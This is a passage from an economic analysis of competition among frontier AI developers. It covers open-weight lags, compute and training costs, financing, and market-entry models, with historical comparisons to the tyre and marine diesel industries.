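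Revenue can be more concentrated than usage because prices differ. In July 2026, a standard test task cost $2.75 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $0.94 on Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). If customers ran the same number of these tasks on each model, each would have half the usage, but Anthropic would receive about 75% of the revenue. The concentration index would be 5,000 by usage and about 6,200 by revenue. Open-weight models widen the difference because other companies can host them and keep the income. Google, Meta and Amazon also earn money from AI inside their search, advertising and cloud businesses, which makes it hard to build a reliable revenue index.

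Even tests of quality give different rankings. On Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google led in mid-November 2026, followed by Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI had no model in the top eight, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology news site. The best Chinese model was 39 points behind the leader, which means users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Differences that matter in demanding work may therefore hardly show in ordinary conversation.

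Fixed thresholds cause a different problem. When every company improves, more of them will pass any fixed score, even if the leader is pulling away. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis announced that six laboratories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, xAI, Z.ai and Meta) had models scoring above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. In this case, four launches in eight days had also brought rivals closer to the leader.

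In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index, which gives most of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. Anthropic and OpenAI then held the top five places, with scores up to 58. Google followed at 50, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12.

The narrowing claim needs a count based on capability, with a stated lag. The other measures answer useful questions about countries, customers and profits.

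| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies setting capability records in a year | 2 in 2024 | 2 in 2026, to August | None |
| Developers within six months of the leader | 1 at the end of 2023 | At least 5 in December 2026 | Wider than in 2023, but unstable |
| Developers within twelve months | 3 in mid-2024 | 10 in August 2026 | Wider, with changes of membership |
| Index of models released, by developer | Near 500 | Near 500 | Little or none |
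| Index of models released, by country | 2,977 in 2023 | 5,539 in part of 2026 | Narrower |
| Index of usage on OpenRouter | No data | 1,149 in July 2026 | Unknown |
| Revenue | No reliable index | No reliable index | Unknown |

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Many of the challengers release their models' weights, so researchers often measure the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the release of the weights. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

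The latest models span a similar range. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic had reached the same level. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo became the best American open-weight model when it came out on 1 December, but it was 175 days behind the frontier and about three months behind Moonshot's model.

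Alibaba and Mistral have published the weights of some of their models but not others. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (2025) as open-weight, but the larger Qwen3-Max (2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (March 2026) as available only through an online service. Mistral published the weights of Large 2 in 2024 for non-commercial use, but not those of Medium 3 in May 2025. We count a company's closed models when measuring how close it is to the frontier, but not when measuring the open-weight lag.

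Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the tests. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. On cybersecurity tests, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months in October for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry and AISI used different tests, so the October figure is not evidence that the lag grew again.

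Public tests probably make open models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. Developers of closed models can do this too, but the longer lag on private tests suggests that developers of open models gain more from it.

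Open models show little sign of catching up soon. Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword studied the same kind of lag and predicted that a frontier-level open model would appear on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, in *Prediction*). Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

### Does a steady lag count as narrowing?

If other developers stay a few months behind the leader, the field is not narrowing in the sense used here, because the number of organisations able to make nearly the best model is not falling. Most of B&W's rivals took more than two years to respond to its turbocharged ship engine, and they still designed large engines during that time. By that standard, every company in the twelve-month group is a close competitor.

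However, AI models improve much faster than ship engines did, and the pace has increased. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose 6 points a year with ordinary models and 14 with reasoning models. A company four months behind was therefore about 2 points behind at the earlier pace and nearly 5 at the later one. If progress speeds up again, the same lag in months will mean an even larger gap in capability.

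Followers could also find it hard to stay a constant distance behind the leaders. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If customers pay most for those tasks, followers will earn less money to spend on developing their next model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term gap as a matter of economics more than ability. Followers could still keep up if their costs are much lower or if a large parent company pays, as with Alibaba and Amazon.

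It also matters whether the followers could continue alone. A developer that relies on the leader's published ideas or trains on its outputs resembles a licensee that builds good engines from someone else's drawings. Moonshot and DeepSeek belong in the count because, unlike those licensees, they design and train their own models. But they may be closer to the leader now than they would be without one to learn from.

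### What the laboratories still publish

In the late 2010s, leading laboratories published most of what a competitor needed to know. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google released the code and weights of its BERT model in 2018, and the code, weights and training text of T5 in 2019.

OpenAI began to hold models back in 2019, when it delayed the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because of concerns about misuse. In 2020 it published a detailed paper on GPT-3, including its size, training data and methods, but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. DeepMind likewise explained in 2022 how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, but did not release the model it had used to show this.

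The larger change came in March 2023, when OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Google withheld similar details about its PaLM 2 model two months later. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months.

The GPT-4 report came only a few months after ChatGPT had turned language models into a large business. This timing resembles that of the American steelmakers, who restricted their patents once Bessemer steel had taken over half the rail market. Safety concerns may also have been sincere, and they are hard to separate from commercial motives because both favour secrecy.

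Epoch AI's data give a rough idea of how much outsiders can still find out. Epoch could estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, three Chinese open-weight models released between December 2025 and January 2026. It has no estimate for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, all released in November 2025.

Meta was the main exception among large American companies. It published the weights of its leading models from 2023 until Llama 4 in April 2025, but a year later it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. OpenAI and Google still release the weights of some models, but not their best ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, scored 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Google's Gemma 4 scored 142 in April 2026, when the company's best model scored 155.

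Most of the strongest models with published weights now come from China. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

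Some groups, including the non-profit Ai2 and a Swiss public consortium, do publish nearly everything, but their models are well behind the frontier. Lambert notes that Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Its June 2026 model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was about 14 months behind the leader on Epoch's index. The leading American companies still publish research on safety and on how models work internally, and test results for new models.

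Knowledge of how to make the best models has become less open since 2019, and especially since 2023, but more organisations have come close to making them. Secrecy has not kept newcomers out so far, probably because researchers change employers, Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, and rivals can learn from a working model what is possible.

### Models that laboratories hold back

These counts and lags cover only released models, but a company can have a better model that it has not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced results from o3 in December 2024 and released the model 117 days later.

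Such delays distort the lag. If the leader waits *d*₁ days between finishing a model and releasing it, and the follower waits *d*₂ days, then

true lag = measured lag + *d*₁ − *d*₂.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's model at release. The true lag would also have been 64 days if both companies had held their models back equally long, but 181 days if Anthropic had held its model back for as long as OpenAI held o3 and Moonshot had released its own immediately.

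Raschka also cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The leaders have more reason to delay a release, since they need time for safety testing and can use an unreleased model in their own research. A challenger usually gains customers and investors by releasing its best model quickly. The leaders are therefore probably further ahead than the published lags indicate, and some developers now counted as within six months of the frontier may be further behind.

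## Rising capital requirements as a cause

Frontier AI has become far more expensive to develop since GPT-4, yet more developers are within a year of the best model than were in 2024. This is partly because customers now spend far more on AI too. Economists who study market entry compare the cost of competing with the size of the market, because firms in a large market can sometimes afford costs that would ruin every firm in a small one.

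### How many firms a market can support

Suppose customers spend *S* a year on a product, whatever its price, and *N* identical firms share the market equally. Each firm then sells *S*/*N*. In the standard model of Antoine Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century French economist, each firm chooses how much to produce, knowing that extra output lowers the price. With this kind of demand, a firm's margin over its unit cost works out at 1/*N* of the price, so it is a half with two firms and a tenth with ten. The firm's yearly profit before fixed costs is therefore

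(*S*/*N*) × (1/*N*) = *S*/*N*².

Each firm must also spend *F* a year to compete at all, however much it sells. This covers research, design and a yearly share of any large initial outlay. Firms keep entering while *S*/*N*² is more than *F* and stop when the two are equal, so

*N* = √(*S*/*F*).

If the size of the market, *S*, is 100 and the cost of competing, *F*, is 1, the market supports ten firms. If *S* quadruples to 400 and *F* rises sixteenfold to 16, it supports only five. If *F* had also quadrupled, there would still be ten firms, and if it had stayed at 1, there would be twenty.

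A rising cost therefore reduces the number of firms only if it grows faster than the market. Because of the square root, *F* has to quadruple relative to *S* to halve the number of firms.

The formula assumes fairly mild price competition. If any two rivals would cut their prices to unit cost, neither could recover *F*, and only one firm would enter. So fierce price competition can lead to fewer firms.

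### When firms choose how much to spend

The formula takes *F* as given, like the price of a standard factory. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms in many industries choose *F*. They can make a product more attractive by spending more on research or advertising, and they have more reason to do so in a larger market. *F* then grows with *S*, and the number of firms stays limited no matter how large the market becomes.

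Suppose a firm that wants a product of quality *u* must spend *F* = *F*₀*u*^β, so that a 1% better product costs about β% more. In Sutton's model, a firm that makes its product 1% better than its rivals' gains about 1% of 2*S*(*N* − 1)²/*N*³ in profit and pays about 1% of β*F*. Firms keep improving their products until the gain equals the cost. Free entry still requires *F* = *S*/*N*². Putting the two conditions together, *S* cancels out and leaves

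(*N* − 1)²/*N* = β/2.

| β (extra cost in % of a 1% better product) | Number of firms |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 |
| 2.7 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 4 |
| 6.4 | 5 |
| 16.2 | 10 |

With β at 4.5, the market supports four firms. If *S* is 400, each spends 25, and if *S* is 1,600, each spends 100. As the market grows, the four firms spend more on improving their products, and there is still no room for a fifth. The cheaper it is to improve quality, the fewer firms survive, because each has more reason to outspend the others. In a very small market, firms spend only the minimum, *F*₀, and their number grows with sales as in the basic formula, until the market is big enough for firms to start outspending each other.

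Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. For products such as salt and sugar, which hardly differ between makers, industries could be much less concentrated in larger countries. For heavily advertised products such as soft drinks and frozen food, a few firms kept large market shares even in the largest countries.

Large marine diesels resemble Sutton's second group. The post-war growth in shipping funded bigger and more efficient engines, but no new designers entered the market.

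The same rise in costs can therefore have different causes and effects. In the basic formula, it comes from outside the market and reduces the number of firms unless the market grows enough to offset it. Sutton's model attributes the rise to the market's own growth, and the number of firms need not fall.

### How research favours the larger firm

Klepper's explanation of shakeouts, in which size and innovation reinforce each other, doesn't need a high cost of entry. The model, which Buenstorf and Klepper set out in their study of tyres, starts from a firm's yearly profit:

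profit = (*p* − *c* + *a* *g*(*r*)) × *Q* − *r* − *m*.

Here *p* is the price, *c* a unit cost common to all firms, *r* the firm's research spending and *Q* its output. Research lowers the firm's unit cost by *a* *g*(*r*), where *a* measures how good the firm is at research and *g* has diminishing returns. The last term, *m*, is the cost of expanding, which stops a newcomer from catching up at once.

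Suppose that spending *r* dollars on research cuts unit cost by 0.002√*r* dollars. A firm that makes a million units a year does best by spending $1 million, which saves $2 a unit, or $2 million in all. A firm that makes 100,000 units does best by spending only $10,000, which saves 20 cents a unit, or $20,000 in all. If it spent $1 million like the larger firm, it would save just $200,000 and lose $800,000. The smaller firm therefore does little research, and its unit cost ends up $1.80 higher than the larger firm's.

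In this model, firms can copy all of last year's improvements for free, but the small ones fall behind again each year because the largest firm does more new research. Eventually the price falls so low that even the most capable newcomer cannot make a profit. Entry stops, the leaders keep expanding, and the smallest and most recent firms leave.

The tyre industry's patents fit this account. Only 75 of the 530 firms that had entered by 1930 ever received a patent. In the 1920s the five largest producers had about 66% of sales but 81% of the patents held by tyre firms. Larger firms may have patented a greater share of their inventions, so their lead in research could have been smaller than their lead in patents.

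AI developers have a similar incentive. A better training method improves a model for all its customers at once, so it is worth more to a company with $40 billion of sales than to one with $1 billion.

### The Banbury mixer

*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) links capital to shakeouts more directly. In its model, one invention creates an industry, and a later one raises the minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which a firm's unit cost is about as low as it can get. New firms rush in to try the new method, but only some firms, new or existing, master it. Those firms expand, the price falls, and the others leave.

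Suppose 100 firms each make 10 units. If the second invention raises the efficient output to 50 units a firm, and lower prices double total sales to 2,000, there is room for only 40 firms.

Jovanovic and MacDonald estimated their model on American tyre makers, whose number fell by more than four-fifths after 1922. They pointed to the Banbury mixer, a machine for mixing rubber with chemicals, as an explanation. Car sales did not seem to explain the fall. The mixer was invented in 1916, which fits with the rush of new tyre firms that began in 1917.

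Klepper and Simons found no single invention behind the shakeout and later studied the role of the cord tyre. Buenstorf and Klepper extended this work and tested the mixer's role directly. Mixing was one of five production stages of roughly equal cost, so even eliminating its cost would have cut production costs by only about a fifth. The supplier sold the mixer in several sizes and helped buyers adapt it to their factories, so it is unlikely that hundreds of firms failed to master it.

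They also searched a list of 12,610 American tyre-related patents. Only 17 mentioned Banbury, and 15 of those were the inventor's own. The phrase "cord tire" appeared in 152. Firms that were making cord tyres in 1920 had a 52% lower yearly exit rate afterwards than firms that were not.

The patents suggest that tyre makers did not have to do much difficult research to use the mixer, which counts against one part of the theory. But a machine can favour large factories even if nobody patents improvements to it, so the mixer may still have contributed.

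Data on tyre makers' capital are a more serious problem for the idea that rising capital requirements kept firms out. Of 162 tyre makers whose products a trade journal listed in 1920, 51 had capital of between $10,000 and $300,000, while 37 had at least $1 million. Small companies could still enter the industry just before the shakeout, but they could not last.

*The life cycle of the U.S. tire industry* (Carree and Thurik, 2000) explains the rise and fall in the number of tyre makers without a decisive invention. In its model, a young industry has high unit costs and high profit margins, which attract firms. As unit costs gradually fall and competition increases, there is less room for the small firms at the edge of the market. Several theories can thus produce this rise and fall, and we cannot tell from the shape of the curve which is right. The evidence on patents and survival favours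 Klepper's account, in which the advantage comes from research and size more than from the price of a factory.

### A model for digital and AI industries

Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, adapt Jovanovic and MacDonald's model to an industry with only a few firms, each large enough to affect the others. Every firm starts small, with high unit costs and a fixed cost it must pay to stay in business. At random times, a small firm discovers how to produce at scale and becomes large, with lower unit costs. Each success makes the market less attractive to the remaining small firms.

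Small firms then face a war of attrition. Each would like to stay if the others left first, so they drop out gradually. Eventually only large firms remain, and there are enough of them that a newcomer would expect to lose money. In one numerical example, each small firm has about a 2% chance a year of becoming large and unit costs 1.3 times a large firm's, and the industry ends with three firms.

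The difference in costs between small and large firms determines how sudden the shakeout is. If there is no difference, the industry has its final number of firms from the start. If small firms' costs are twice as high, they stay only for the chance to become large, so nearly all of them remain until the last place for a large firm is taken and then leave at once.

This is an argument for late intervention. Firms that enter for the prize care mainly about what the industry will be like once it has concentrated, so a government promise to subsidise small firms at that point affects their decisions from the beginning. In the extreme case, subsidies to the young industry are unnecessary. Waiting also lets a government learn about costs and demand before it decides how much to spend.

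The argument holds only under certain conditions. The government may have to promise more than it will later want to pay, and firms that expect it to break the promise will need some support earlier. If the first large firm can drive out the others, for instance with predatory prices, the government has to be ready to act immediately. Beraja and Buera also assume that potential entrants are still available after the shakeout. That may be realistic for a food-delivery app, but in large marine diesels no outside designer took the opportunity that new fuels offered. If frontier AI developers disbanded their research teams, there might be nobody able to use a late subsidy.

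Beraja and Buera studied how much scale matters among firms funded by venture capital in 155 American digital and AI industries. They compared a large firm, at the 90th percentile of size, with a small one at the 10th. In the median industry, the large firm was 40 times bigger. The ratio was above 35 in more than 80% of the industries and reached about 120 in a few, such as short-term rentals. It was 33 for American carmakers when they were most numerous. Beraja and Buera conclude that most of these industries need less early support for competition than the car industry did.

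Their data are little help in judging who can build the best AI model. The industries include consumer payments, holiday rentals and applications of machine learning. Most of the firms in them do not train frontier models, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba develop theirs inside large listed companies. The median ratio is also only about a fifth higher than the ratio for cars. Their model is more useful than the data here because it explains why investors fund years of losses at several AI companies when they expect only a few to survive.

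### The case that frontier AI is a natural monopoly

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal, while each additional answer costs little, so the average cost per answer falls as the number of answers grows. If a model costs $100 million to train and a cent per answer to run, the average cost is 11 cents over a billion answers and 1.1 cents over a hundred billion.

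Large AI companies have several advantages besides capital. One model can write code, plan holidays and answer questions about medicine, so a company with one very good model can enter many markets by making small changes to it. Large technology companies also have private data that newcomers lack. Few engineers know how to build the best models, and most of them already work for the leaders, so an entrant has to pay them more to move. The leaders have also begun to keep their methods secret.

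Vipra and Korinek expected few producers at the frontier and strong competition behind it. They did not think costs in 2023 were high enough to keep newcomers out for long. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $100 million or more, and Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. They expected the serious barrier to come with larger models, and cited a projection that if models kept growing at the same rate, by 2036 the computing for a single model would cost more than the American economy produces.

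Three years later, their forecast looks about right in that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set records on Epoch AI's index, with many other developers behind them. The step from there to monopoly is less convincing. They note that a single producer would avoid paying several times to train similar models, but firms don't enter a market to minimise its total costs. In the first example above, a single firm could have paid the fixed cost of 1 once, but ten firms enter and each pay it because each can cover its own costs.

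### What one training run costs

Estimates for a frontier training run in 2026 differ by about a factor of ten. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, puts it at roughly $1.5 billion, rising to between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030. These are scenarios and not recorded costs. They assume that training compute grows 2.5 times a year while the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% if memory chips remain scarce. Over four years, the first assumption multiplies the cost by

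2.5⁴ × 0.75⁴ ≈ 12,

and the second by about 26.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest much cheaper training runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as pre-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

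An Nvidia H100 chip can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Even at twice the rent, the run would cost less than a fifth of Matsuoka's estimate.

Part of the difference may come from which models one considers. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more compute. Anthropic may also be unusual. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. Still, a company can now train a record-setting model for an amount of money that hundreds of firms could raise.

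### What it costs to stay in

Staying at the frontier costs far more than the $140 million for a single training run of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. At this rate, Anthropic spends $140 million in little more than a day.

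Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to running Claude for customers. This supports Vipra and Korinek's view that fixed costs dominate, but the main fixed cost is no longer the training run they had in mind.

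Research takes so much computing because developers have to try many ideas at considerable scale to find the few that work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

By this formula, a laboratory with the same staff as the leader makes progress 54% as fast if it has a quarter of the leader's research compute, and 35% as fast if it has a tenth. The exponents are a modelling choice, but they illustrate why a laboratory with much less compute can stay fairly close to the leader for a while, and why it would keep falling further behind if it had to make every discovery itself.

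Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs, yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because a developer needs a lot of compute to find a good method, even if using it takes little.

Having the most compute doesn't guarantee the best model. Epoch AI lists five laboratories at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI but set records in 2026. Meta had more than most of its competitors, but its models were behind the frontier at the time. Moonshot and Alibaba were not on the list, but by August 2026 both were within six months of the leader.

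| Cost | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4 (finished 2022) | Over $100 million | Press estimate |
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations | About $140 million | Calculated from an assumed chip and rent |
| Frontier training run, 2026 | About $1.5 billion | Matsuoka's scenario |
| Anthropic's computing, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's computing, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI |
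| OpenAI's computing, 2026 | About $50 billion | Company commitment |
| One-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion to build, $0.9 billion a year to run | Epoch AI |

### How much of the money is sunk

Headlines about AI investment usually give much larger sums. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year. That total covers more than the cost of competing at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing capacity probably isn't used for frontier AI. Cloud companies also rent it to other businesses and use it for search, advertising and recommendations.

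A data centre is also much easier to put to another use than a research programme. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, which buys buildings, power connections and chips that somebody else can use. Matsuoka reports that xAI has leased its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which would be more than a third of Anthropic's computing bill. A developer that gives up on frontier models can therefore recover much of its investment in hardware, as long as demand for computing holds up, but not what it has spent on experiments, salaries and training runs. Doxford, similarly, could not have recovered its £100,000 if nobody had bought its engine.

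Renting also makes entry easier, because a newcomer doesn't have to build anything. But the newcomer still has to pay current prices, while established companies own chips they bought earlier. Running a model mostly means moving its weights from memory to the processor, so Matsuoka compares costs per petabyte moved. In 2026 a newcomer with new chips pays about 17.4 cents, including the cost of the chips. A company with older, paid-off chips needs only 5.4 cents to cover its running costs.

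This ratio of 3.2 measures how far established companies could cut prices for simple work to keep a newcomer out without losing money on their old chips. It exaggerates the difference in average costs, since these companies are also buying new chips at high prices.

### Who can raise the money

High costs exclude a firm only if it cannot raise the money. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, when it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion in loans from outside investors, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply.

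About $34.5 billion of this pays for specialised Google chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, for which Google gives a similar but more limited guarantee.

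The guarantees make borrowing cheaper. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed loan, of $24 billion, and 8.5% on $4.5 billion without a guarantee. At the higher rate, interest on the $24 billion would have been $660 million a year more. Broadcom's guarantee doesn't account for all of the difference, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier computing soon. That seems right for Anthropic, which was already a leader, but it is weaker evidence about newcomers, because suppliers have to choose which customers to guarantee and will prefer those that look likely to survive. Even so, the American start-up Thinking Machines got within a year of the frontier in July 2026, so a small company with well-known founders can evidently still raise enough to come close.

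Suppliers' guarantees also make the developers less independent. Google competes with Anthropic, but it sells it chips and guarantees some of the rent. If suppliers became more cautious, several developers could lose access to cheap capital at once.

### Are costs outgrowing the market?

The entry formula can be roughly checked against recent figures. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much as these two combined, which would be roughly $7 billion. *S* is then about $80 billion, excluding the AI revenue of Google and other large companies. *F* can be estimated as the two-thirds or more of Anthropic's $40 billion that does not go to serving customers, or about $27 billion a year.

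| Yearly fixed cost per developer | Developers that an $80 billion market supports |
|---|---|
| $27 billion | 1.7 |
| $3.2 billion | 5 |
| $0.8 billion | 10 |

On these figures, the market of early 2026 could not have supported even two companies that each spent as much as Anthropic. Yet at least five developers are within six months of the leader, and ten were within a year of it in August.

Three things explain the gap. First, the leaders base their spending on the revenue they expect next year, and Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Second, Alibaba, Amazon, Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses. Third, followers spend much less than leaders. Six Chinese firms have a combined revenue of $7 billion, so they cannot each be spending $27 billion a year unless someone is covering enormous losses.

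So *F* has at least two values, one for leading and one for following, and the first may be rising while the second falls. Matsuoka expects the cost of matching the previous generation of frontier models to fall from tens of millions of dollars towards $5 million by 2030, while the cost of a new frontier run rises at least twelvefold. The estimate for followers assumes that they can build on published models and learn from the leaders' outputs, so it is not the cost of matching those models independently.

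Growth rates show better than these levels whether *F* is outgrowing *S*. Spending on computing grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (You). Epoch AI found that after each company reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's sales grew tenfold a year, slowing to sevenfold after July 2025, while OpenAI's grew 3.4-fold a year. Sales have therefore grown faster than computing costs at both companies, by a wide margin at Anthropic and a narrow one at OpenAI.

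In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. This implied costs of more than twice its revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, its computing bill, the largest part of its costs, was running at less than the annualised revenue it had reached in May.

The capital needed to lead has therefore risen enormously, but so far it has not outgrown the market. This is closer to Sutton's model than to a fixed cost that rises on its own. Kaplan's figures strengthen that reading. If a record-setting model takes only about a day of Anthropic's computing budget, most of the budget goes to research that the company chooses to do because its rivals are doing it and the market is large enough to reward it. In such an industry one would expect a small, fairly stable group of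 leaders, and for now three companies fit that description.

The balance could change quickly, because the companies are committing to costs years in advance. Anthropic's filing lists about $800 billion in chip contracts. If the leaders' fixed costs tripled every year for two years while the market did not grow, *F* would rise ninefold relative to *S*, and the formula would give a third as many leaders. But Matsuoka's scenarios for training costs imply growth of only 1.9 to 2.2 times a year until 2030. Revenue could keep up with that even if its growth slowed a great deal from its recent pace.

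## Exhausted easy gains as a cause

The other proposed cause of narrowing is that the easy improvements run out. This can mean three things. Each further gain may take more research than the last. Producers may settle on one design, so newcomers can no longer win customers with a different kind of product. Or the technology may get so close to its limit that hardly anyone can improve it.

| What runs out | Effect on competition | Number of producers |
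|---|---|---|
| Cheap improvements | Large firms can spread the cost of research over more sales | Falls, unless followers can copy cheaply |
| Alternative designs | Firms compete on cost and production, which favours large ones | Falls soon after a design wins |
| All improvements | The leaders stop advancing and others catch up | Stays level or rises |

### When each gain takes more research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, still make the most advanced chips. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs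 hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) cites an estimate that research productivity across the whole economy halved about every 13 years until language models began to help.

Economists often describe this with a formula like the one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

growth rate of *A* = *α* *S*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* the number of researchers and *α* a constant. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. The higher *β* is, the faster ideas get harder to find. With the paper's values of 0.75 for *λ* and 2.4 for *β*, each doubling of technology means that the same growth rate takes

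2^(2.4/0.75) ≈ 9.2

times as many researchers.

Some researchers dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists their main objections: ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or research may have become less disruptive without becoming less efficient.

As in Klepper's explanation of shakeouts, costlier research favours large firms because they gain more from each improvement. Suppose an improvement costs $50 million to develop and raises profit by 1% of sales. A firm with $40 billion of sales would gain $400 million and will develop it, but a firm with $1 billion of sales would gain only $10 million and will not. The smaller firm can still keep up if it can copy the improvement for less than $10 million. In that case, harder research slows the leader more than the follower, and the gap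 between them shrinks.

### Dominant designs and shakeouts

William Abernathy and James Utterback argued in the 1970s that firms in a young industry compete by trying different versions of the product, until most adopt a dominant design and concentrate on making it more cheaply. Utterback and Fernando Suárez later used this idea to explain shakeouts. Small firms can enter while nobody knows which version buyers will prefer, but many of them leave once one version has won. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) cites this work for the point that the shift to a dominant design favours organisations large enough to benefit from economies of scale.

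The dates do not always fit the theory. Utterback and Suárez date the dominant design in American cars to 1923, when the all-steel closed body appeared, but by Klepper's count the number of carmakers had peaked about 14 years earlier. An earlier design, such as Ford's Model T of 1908, would match better, but the theory is hard to test if the shakeout helps decide which design counts as dominant. The dates fit better for tyres, since the cord tyre was taking over just before the number of producers fell.

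Klepper and Simons found neither an invention nor a dominant design behind the four shakeouts they studied. They propose that innovation gradually made some of the early entrants dominant. In this explanation, easy gains do not have to run out. An industry can lose most of its producers while its product is still improving quickly, because the largest firms are making most of the improvements.

### Which meaning fits ship engines

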